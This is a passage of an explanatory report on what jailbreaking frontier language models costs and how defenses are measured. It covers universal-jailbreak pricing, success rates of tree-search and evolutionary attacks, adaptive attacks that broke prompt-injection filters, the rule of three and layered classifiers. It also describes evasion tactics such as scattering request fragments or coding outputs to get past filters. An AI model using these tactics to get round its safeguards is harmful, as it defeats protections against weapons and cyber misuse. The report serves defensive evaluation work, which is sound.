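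By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 for chemical weapons, $136 for radiological and nuclear weapons, $164 for explosives and $206 for cyberattacks. An attacker who skipped the first test and ran the full test on every variant would pay $954 for the cyber jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cyber cost of $24, apparently using the simple average, and describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain. In the more detailed estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken, possibly because many cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just passed the threshold.

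The same attack on the same model can cost $24, $206 or $954, depending on the calculation. In every calculation that Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini, and Gemini was cheaper than the other two models, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

These figures cover only the fees for using the models. They leave out the cost of the toolkit, the test requests, the expert's time and any new accounts the attacker has to open if the company closes the old ones. According to the announcement, the figures are not market prices for jailbreaks.

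Some attackers spend much less because they don't have to search for a jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested. Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues sent each of their 180 technical requests ten times with no disguise, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 of them at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

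### The price of a single answer

An attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports how often an automated campaign in June 2026 succeeded on individual requests to two Anthropic models. The campaign covered 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from copyright to malware. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

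| Attack | What one attempt includes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | A search of up to three rounds on one request, keeping the most promising prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Repeated rewriting (part of the requests) | Up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| Persuasion | One rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | One of six standard alterations | 0.17% | 0.04% |

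These results are compatible with those of Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The tree search wrote a new prompt for each request, so each prompt had to work for only one request. Most of the requests were also outside the domains that Timm and colleagues tested. On cybersecurity requests, the tree search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% of the time against Fable 5.

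The success rates depend heavily on whether they are counted per search, per message or per request. With Franco's settings, a tree search that starts from one prompt can send up to 24 messages. If every search sent that many, the 8.52% success rate per search would be about 0.4% per message. The fixed alterations succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, or 0.17%, but each request received six attempts, so they may have succeeded on up to 1% of the requests.

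The success rate also depends on how many judges must agree that an attack worked. For tree search and persuasion combined, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.76% under the four-judge rule. It would have been 10.39% if one judge had been enough and 1.37% if all five had been required.

Opus 4.8 returned text in 91% of these attempts and Fable 5 in 56%. Among attempts that returned text, the tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus and 9.7% against Fable, so nearly all of Fable's advantage against this attack came from returning none. Franco treats this as a reason not to call Fable more robust to search. But a blocked message is still a failed attempt that costs the attacker money, so the success rate over all attempts is the right one for estimating cost.

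Before the judges' final check, the tree search against Fable 5 had 477 apparent successes. The first round produced 247 of them, and all later rounds together added fewer than the first. Franco later tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, and persuasion alone worked 7.63% of the time, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. A different model wrote the attacks in the later test, so the size of the change is uncertain, but an update can evidently make a model easier to attack.

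### From a rate to a number of messages

Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt in its public competitions. In the one that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, the rate of successful breaks ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message has the same chance of success, and earlier messages make no difference, the expected number of messages is 1 divided by the rate:

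1 / 0.003 ≈ 333 for GPT-6.1 Terra, and 1 / 0.114 ≈ 9 for Nemotron

Both assumptions are doubtful. Some requests are much harder to break than others, as is also the case with repeated sampling. An attacker may also use nine messages to prepare for a tenth that succeeds. This counts as one break in ten attempts, even though the first nine messages were part of the attack.

Success rates also vary between attackers. In another set of Gray Swan's figures, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had had a 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up early, since a few heavy users may have sent most of the messages, but differences in skill probably matter too. An average participant could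 therefore need far more messages than the overall rate suggests, and an expert far fewer.

The message counts also leave out the participants' time. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports another $300,000 for the version launched in October 2026. Prizes show what a company pays for attacks, which can be much more or much less than the value of the work that went into them.

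### The quality of the answers

A jailbreak is less useful if the answers it produces are wrong. In 2025, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". They made models refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as math problems, and then jailbroke them. Some attacks got past the refusals but reduced accuracy by as much as 92%.

Even a moderate loss of accuracy would matter for a long task. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right 36% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy of each step to 80%, this falls to about 1%. An attacker without expert knowledge might not be able to find the mistakes, and testing the procedure could cost far more than the jailbreak did.

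Developers can't count on this effect, however. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. If so, jailbreaking degrades answers least in the most capable models, which could do the most harm. In Timm and colleagues' own test, graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. The $58 is therefore the price of answers that look useful, and correct ones could cost more.

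Price and success rate also don't show how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. In a proposal for rating cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a rating system in November 2026. The system would grade a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, the range of requests it works on and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

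## What does testing against adaptive attackers cost, and what does passing prove?

The search that found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used only static attacks. An attacker who studies a defense and adapts the attack to its responses may do much better. Testing against such attackers takes skilled people, a lot of computation or both. It ends when the testers either find a working attack or run out of time or money, and the second outcome is hard to interpret.

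### Image defenses that passed their own tests

Researchers learned from work on image classifiers how much adaptive testing matters. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting maliciously altered images and bypassed them all. The designers had not thoroughly tested their methods against attackers who know about the detector and can search for an image that fools both it and the classifier.

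In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defenses from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by disrupting the attacker's calculations, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Suppose, for example, that a defense rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16. A gradient attack relies on the effects of tiny changes, but rounding usually erases them. The attack stops making progress and the defense looks robust, even though nearby pictures still fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating how to change the picture, then put it back to check the result.

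By 2020, designers often tried to test their defenses adaptively, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke 13 defenses whose designers had tried this. Tramèr's team had to understand each defense well enough to find its weakness and build an attack around it, because running a standard program was not enough.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defenses with methods tuned to each. The original tests of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero. The team tested two defenses against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an e-mail, file or web page that the model reads while working for a user. The results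 therefore apply to jailbreaks partly by analogy, although defenders use the same kinds of training and filters against both.

Three of the defenses change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Three train the model, mostly on known attacks. Four are filters, and two run a check that the attacker presumably doesn't know about.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the system responds, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

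| Method | Where new attempts come from | Budget | Defenses attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Calculated changes to individual tokens | 500 steps of 512 queries in the standard version | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that improves through training on its own successes | At least 32 sessions of 5 attempts per test case | 4 |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries per test case | 8 |
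| Human contest | More than 500 participants | $20,000 in prizes | At least 5 |

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, a defense that adds an optimized text to the prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. It also succeeded in every case against the other two defenses it targeted. The gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests against RPO, but the team considers such attacks unreliable on text and did not use them on any other defense.

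The evolutionary search ran on 80 test cases in which an AI agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings. The table gives results for two models. Its first column of figures shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed with each defense in place:

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Static attack (Gemini) | Search (Gemini) | Median queries to first success (Gemini) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
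|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
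| MELON (hidden second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the search broke the unprotected model in 75% of cases. A developer who relied on the static attack would have concluded that the unprotected model was secure.

Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, but PIGuard held the search to 71% on Gemini. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the model completed. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. But the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs, so the true difference could be smaller. The team expects a larger budget would produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

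The team also left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not succeed in most test cases. The paper therefore provides evidence about defenses based on prompts, training and filters, but not about every possible design.

### The choice not to limit the attacker

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to find out whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They borrow this standard from cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. By that standard, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours provides no real security.

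The standard suits a designer who claims that a defense stops attacks. It is less suited to a company that claims only that attacks cost more than most attackers can pay, because the paper doesn't report how much computation or money its attacks took. The number of queries gives some indication. Against Gemini, the median rose from 13 with no defense to at most 46, about 3.5 times as many. The median covers only successful searches, so it understates the added work, but an attacker could easily afford a few dozen queries. Each query also involves a call to a critic model that scores the result, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the new attempts eight at a time.

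Secrecy made attacks on MELON only somewhat harder. On Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had its paper and implementation.

### People against programs

Participants in the human contest chose their targets from 40 challenges and didn't know which defense, if any, they faced. Together they beat all 40. Researchers could compare people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%.

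Much of this advantage came from the number of people involved. Up to several hundred people tried each combination, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did.

Most of the crowd's submissions failed. In the detailed results, the success rate per submission ranged from 0.0%, after rounding, to 43.7%. In 17 of 30 comparisons, the rate was higher with a defense than without one. The defenses are unlikely to have weakened the models that often. Participants differed in skill, chose how much effort to put into each challenge and could learn from one challenge to the next, so the rate per submission depends heavily on who was submitting. A low rate from a public contest may mostly reflect how many beginners took part.

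### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Gradient attacks that took little compute used to break defenses for image models far more effectively than any person could, so a researcher could test a new defense by adapting some code. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers working on language models have lost this advantage and several others.

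The problem is harder to define, partly because harm has no formal definition and the attacker can type anything. Chatbots are hard to certify for the same reasons. It also isn't always clear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but learns nothing new.

Chatbots are harder to defend than image models. Gradient attacks work poorly on text because an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't make tiny adjustments. Adversarial training for images works best when a program keeps finding strong new attacks during training. No program reliably finds the strongest attacks on a chatbot, so developers train on the attacks they know about.

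Finally, results are harder to evaluate. Many tests use a language model as the judge, and an attack that fools the chatbot may fool the judge too. If a defense uses the same judge to block harmful answers, it will get a perfect score regardless of how well it works. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that jailbreaks might be a conceptually simpler problem than altered images. An image classifier has to be able to give every label in the right context, whereas a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent in any context. The objection is partly convincing for the most dangerous subjects, because a company can block a wide range of related requests and accept that some of them will be harmless. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders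 and attackers often ask for the same thing. The overall argument explains why a convincing test now takes so much effort, but it doesn't show that safeguards can't improve.

### Who can afford an adaptive test?

The evolutionary search covered 32 setups, each a model with or without a defense. It ran 80 cases per setup with up to 800 queries per case, for a maximum of about 2 million queries. The reinforcement learning attack also used a proprietary model without safety training, and few universities could obtain such a model. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

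Developers of leading models can spend far more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000. Four private testing organizations also worked on the model for more than a month.

OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved 0%. This last result comes from a static test, which shows only that a known attack no longer works.

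Independent evaluators usually have less money and access. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running a new search against the live model for every variant and request would have been too expensive. Even a well-funded outsider sees only the final reply. OpenAI let its testers see its safety monitor's reasoning and how its classifiers labeled each message, which real attackers can't see. This access lets testers find weaknesses with much less effort than an attacker would need, so it can partly offset the defender's disadvantage. But only the developer can grant it, and a developer who wants a good result has little reason to make the test as hard as possible.

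### The rule of three

The example with 50 switches used a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three: if n independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

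p ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

By this rule, although the 1,000 random variants tried against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, up to 300,000 of the 10^8 variants could still be universal jailbreaks. To show that at most one in a million is a universal jailbreak, or 100 of the 10^8, a tester would need to try about 3 million variants without a success. The random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3.70 per variant, so this would cost about $11 million at the same price.

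Errors by the judge weaken the limit. If a judge misses 23.6% of successful answers, as Timm and colleagues' automated graders did, the limit for a test that counts single answers rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

The rule applies only if the attempts are independent and come from the same source as the attacks the developer is worried about. Attempts in a real test are often closely related. If ten people each try one idea in 100 slightly different wordings, the 1,000 failures may provide little more information than ten. The limit is 26% for ten independent failures, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

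An adaptive attacker breaks the rule more thoroughly because each new attempt depends on the replies to earlier ones, so the probability of success changes as the attacker learns. A random sample doesn't contain the attempts such an attacker would eventually make, and enlarging the sample doesn't fix this.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how large the error can be. Zero successes in 80 cases would put an upper limit of about 3.7% on the static attack's success rate. That limit may well hold for new cases with the same static attack, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the cases, about 20 times the limit.

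When a developer changes the safeguards in response to an attack, the count of failures should, strictly speaking, restart from zero, because the earlier failures came from a different system.

### A lower bound on the price of a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to put a price on jailbreaks they did not find. Their cost formula, described earlier, needs the average number of variants that an attacker would try before finding a universal jailbreak. This is the number of variants tested divided by the number of universal ones. With none found, the division is impossible, so they replace the zero with 3, the largest number that the rule allows at 95% confidence. An attacker would then try at least

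1,000 / 3 ≈ 333 variants

on average, and the cost of trying that many is the lower bound. Timm and colleagues give it as $14,200.

The bound depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If the team had tested 10,000 variants and found nothing, the same method would have given a bound of $142,000 for the same model. A test of 1,000 variants supports a bound of only 333, so for this kind of attacker, the tester has to pay for about three times as many variants as the attacker is shown to need. A company that wanted to show that random search costs attackers at least $1 million on average would therefore need to spend about $3 million, if both sides tested each variant in the same way.

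The $14,200 figure is probably too high for the careful attacker described earlier, who tries each variant eight times and continues to 103 attempts only with the survivors. Against a model where hardly any variant survives the first test, the formula puts this attacker's cost at about a thirteenth of the cost of trying every variant 103 times, yet the published bound is $14,200 for both attackers. If that bound is right for the attacker who makes all 103 attempts, the bound for the careful one is about $1,100. The published figure is also the same for models with different prices, so it should not be treated as an estimate for any particular model.

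The bound is also an average, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If three variants in 1,000 were universal, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding one within the first 33 tried. The bound covers only attackers who pick from these variants at random, without expert judgment or feedback from the model.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

A test that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish a refused prompt that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of working from one that had a one-in-a-trillion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's chance of working and use the highest values in a small sample to predict the highest value in a much larger one.

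Let p(n) be the chance of failure for the most dangerous prompt that one would expect among n prompts. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln p(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest values in the sample. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict rare floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern. In the following invented example, −ln p halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold:

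| Prompts | −ln p | Chance of failure for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast implies that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that works about 8% of the time. A user who repeated that prompt a few dozen times would very likely get an answer.

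To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that a target model would produce a particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. The targets were two older Claude models and their versions from before safety training. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the value for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%.

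The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors seldom changed the absolute risk by much. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the data.

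The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the experiment took at least a million answers, and finding the key term didn't establish that the instructions were correct.

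The method draws more information from each prompt than the rule of three does, but it gives a best guess rather than an upper limit with a stated confidence. It also relies on the same assumption about where the prompts come from. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. The method is better suited to predicting what will happen when millions of ordinary users send the kinds of prompts a company has already seen.

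### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Two groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and reached what look like opposite results. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing up to the launch, according to OpenAI's system card, which summarizes the Institute's findings. The tests differed in almost every respect:

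| | Timm and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Week of July 13 | Several rounds before the launch on July 9 |
| System tested | The public release | Earlier versions, which OpenAI changed in response to each round |
| Access | Ordinary developer access | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
| Attacks | 1,500 static variants | Attacks that experts developed with this feedback |
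| Tasks | Single requests, some with a follow-up | Included long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Result | No universal jailbreak in any domain | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

Both results can be correct, because Timm and colleagues tested a stronger system with weaker attacks. The system was stronger because OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the Institute had reported before the model went on sale. The two groups may also have set different thresholds for "universal", and Timm and colleagues' automated graders missed about 11% of successful cyber jailbreaks, but neither difference is likely to explain a result of zero.

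The same contrast appeared with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either.

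The Institute's results matter especially for long tasks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would face a steep rise in effort. Some of the Institute's jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, so an attacker using them would not need a new one for each exchange.

The Institute had information that an ordinary attacker lacks, and Kahn (2026) points out in a *Fortune* article that this access probably made the work faster. Still, experts with this access found universal jailbreaks within hours in a system that OpenAI was also searching for jailbreaks, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. This fits the results of the human contest and suggests that a large automated search can't yet replace skilled testers.

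It is less clear how well the released version would resist the same experts. The Institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Stanislav Fort, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, says that blocking the reported attacks stops them but not the whole category. The clean result from Timm and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since their static variants would probably miss a new attack of the kind the Institute develops.

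The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers more than one model. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and the smaller model Luna in August 2026, while users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes the safeguards as the same set, but the model itself had changed, and both tests described here came before that change.

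## Can defenders make attacks expensive without a proof?

A well-funded group can find a jailbreak that takes an expert several hours, but a lone amateur perhaps can't. Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can therefore aim for a work factor (the effort an attack requires) that exceeds the likely attackers' resources. The theorem that some models defeat every fast prompt filter doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't establish how much work it takes to attack any particular system.

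*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's filters, focuses on attackers without scientific training who want to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such an attacker needs detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up and can't check whether they are right, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use. The most successful tester in the paper's first trial got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting detailed help at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting it at every step would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks because these work on nearly all of the steps at once, so the steps are no longer independent.

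### Two filters that each miss 5%

Layered safeguards rely on the same kind of multiplication, because a successful attack has to get past the input filter, the internal monitors and the output filter.

Suppose a developer tries 10,000 attacks on two filters, and each filter misses 500 of them, or 5%. If the misses are independent, the second filter also misses 5% of the 500 attacks that got past the first. Only 25 attacks then get past both:

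0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If both filters miss the same 500 attacks, the combined miss rate is 5%, and the second filter adds nothing. An attacker who picked attacks at random would need about 20 tries on average, compared with 400 if the filters' misses were independent.

The rule that always holds is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters have the same miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss an attack is m² + ρm(1 − m). When m is 5%, a modest correlation of 0.3 raises this combined miss rate to 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

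Two filters can miss the same attacks because they were trained on the same examples or because neither works well in a certain language. A software bug can also disable several layers at once. During the first trial of Anthropic's filters, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this bug.

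Sharma and colleagues used a sample of prompts from that trial to measure how much protection each layer added. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% when an output filter was added too. The output filter therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had passed the other layers. That fraction is the conditional rate that the rule requires, so the 0.5% doesn't assume that the layers fail independently.

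Cunningham and colleagues looked for defense layers that make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the scores of a linear probe and a separate filter agreed less than those of two separate filters. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. The researchers chose each combination's weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

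These measurements come from fixed collections of attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that every layer misses, so the layers' failures can overlap more than measured. Attackers may also learn which layer blocked them and work on one layer at a time. In the example, this could take about 20 + 20 tries instead of 20 × 20, if the methods that bypass each layer can be combined. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer responds.

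### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model writes example requests and answers for each subject, then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak styles. The filters are trained on these examples. The output filter updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

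In the first trial, 183 active participants attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. None of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The company paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour, probably far less than skilled testers would charge. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much to be usable as a product.

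A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation per query by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. These attacks did not adapt to the filters, so they were a weaker test than the human trial.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

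Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week and did not investigate users who kept triggering them. But real attackers have more than a week.

### Four designs compared

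Cunningham and colleagues started on the next generation by finding new weaknesses in the old one. Attackers could split a request into fragments and scatter them through a longer text, or have the model answer in coded language that the output filter couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together, then looked for ways to run it with less computation.

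These disguises also make the answers worse. One attack of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. A filter can therefore make a jailbreak less useful even without blocking it, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

The table compares the four designs. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of the eight test questions:

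| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals in real traffic | Added computation (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

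The last design appears almost four times as hard to break as the first, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, that many queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and paying more for attacks that worked on more questions.

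The time testers needed didn't rise steadily across the designs either. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks against the first design, and 100 hours on the only one against the second. The single vulnerability they reported in the last design was not universal and took 30 hours.

The savings in computation are much clearer. The version from early 2025 added about a quarter to the model's own computation. If the first design in the table added the same amount, the last one adds less than 1%. The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers that the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

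Wrongful refusals are also rare on average. The last design refused one query in 2,000, and some of those were presumably harmful. The researchers compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 version, but their rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture. The remaining refusals probably mostly affect scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

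### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures the work factor by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The 40-fold rise mentioned earlier comes from its December 2025 trends report, in which the time rose from 10 minutes for one system to more than 7 hours for a later one. The experts could break the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one.

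Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the Institute found that recent releases varied greatly in how well they resisted attack. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some of them. Differences in model capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. The Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put into them.

Companies focus their defenses on a few subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

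The newer figures, which are the six hours The Decoder reported for GPT-5.5 and the sometimes only hours needed for GPT-5.6, are for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, says the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking, so an attacker would lose little of that performance by using them. These figures don't show whether the time needed for biology has kept rising, because the Institute had unusual access to GPT-5.6's safeguards and cyber requests are harder to separate from legitimate work than biological ones. The posts listed by the Institute (AISI) run to late October 2026 and include no second trends report.

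Developers have evidently increased the time some attacks take from minutes to hours, but experts can still carry them out. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* stated that its team had jailbroken every model it had tested. Seven hours of an expert's time at an assumed rate of $200 an hour costs $1,400, so money is a small obstacle for anyone who can hire such an expert. The safeguards offer more protection against people who can't hire one.

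### Bans and query monitoring

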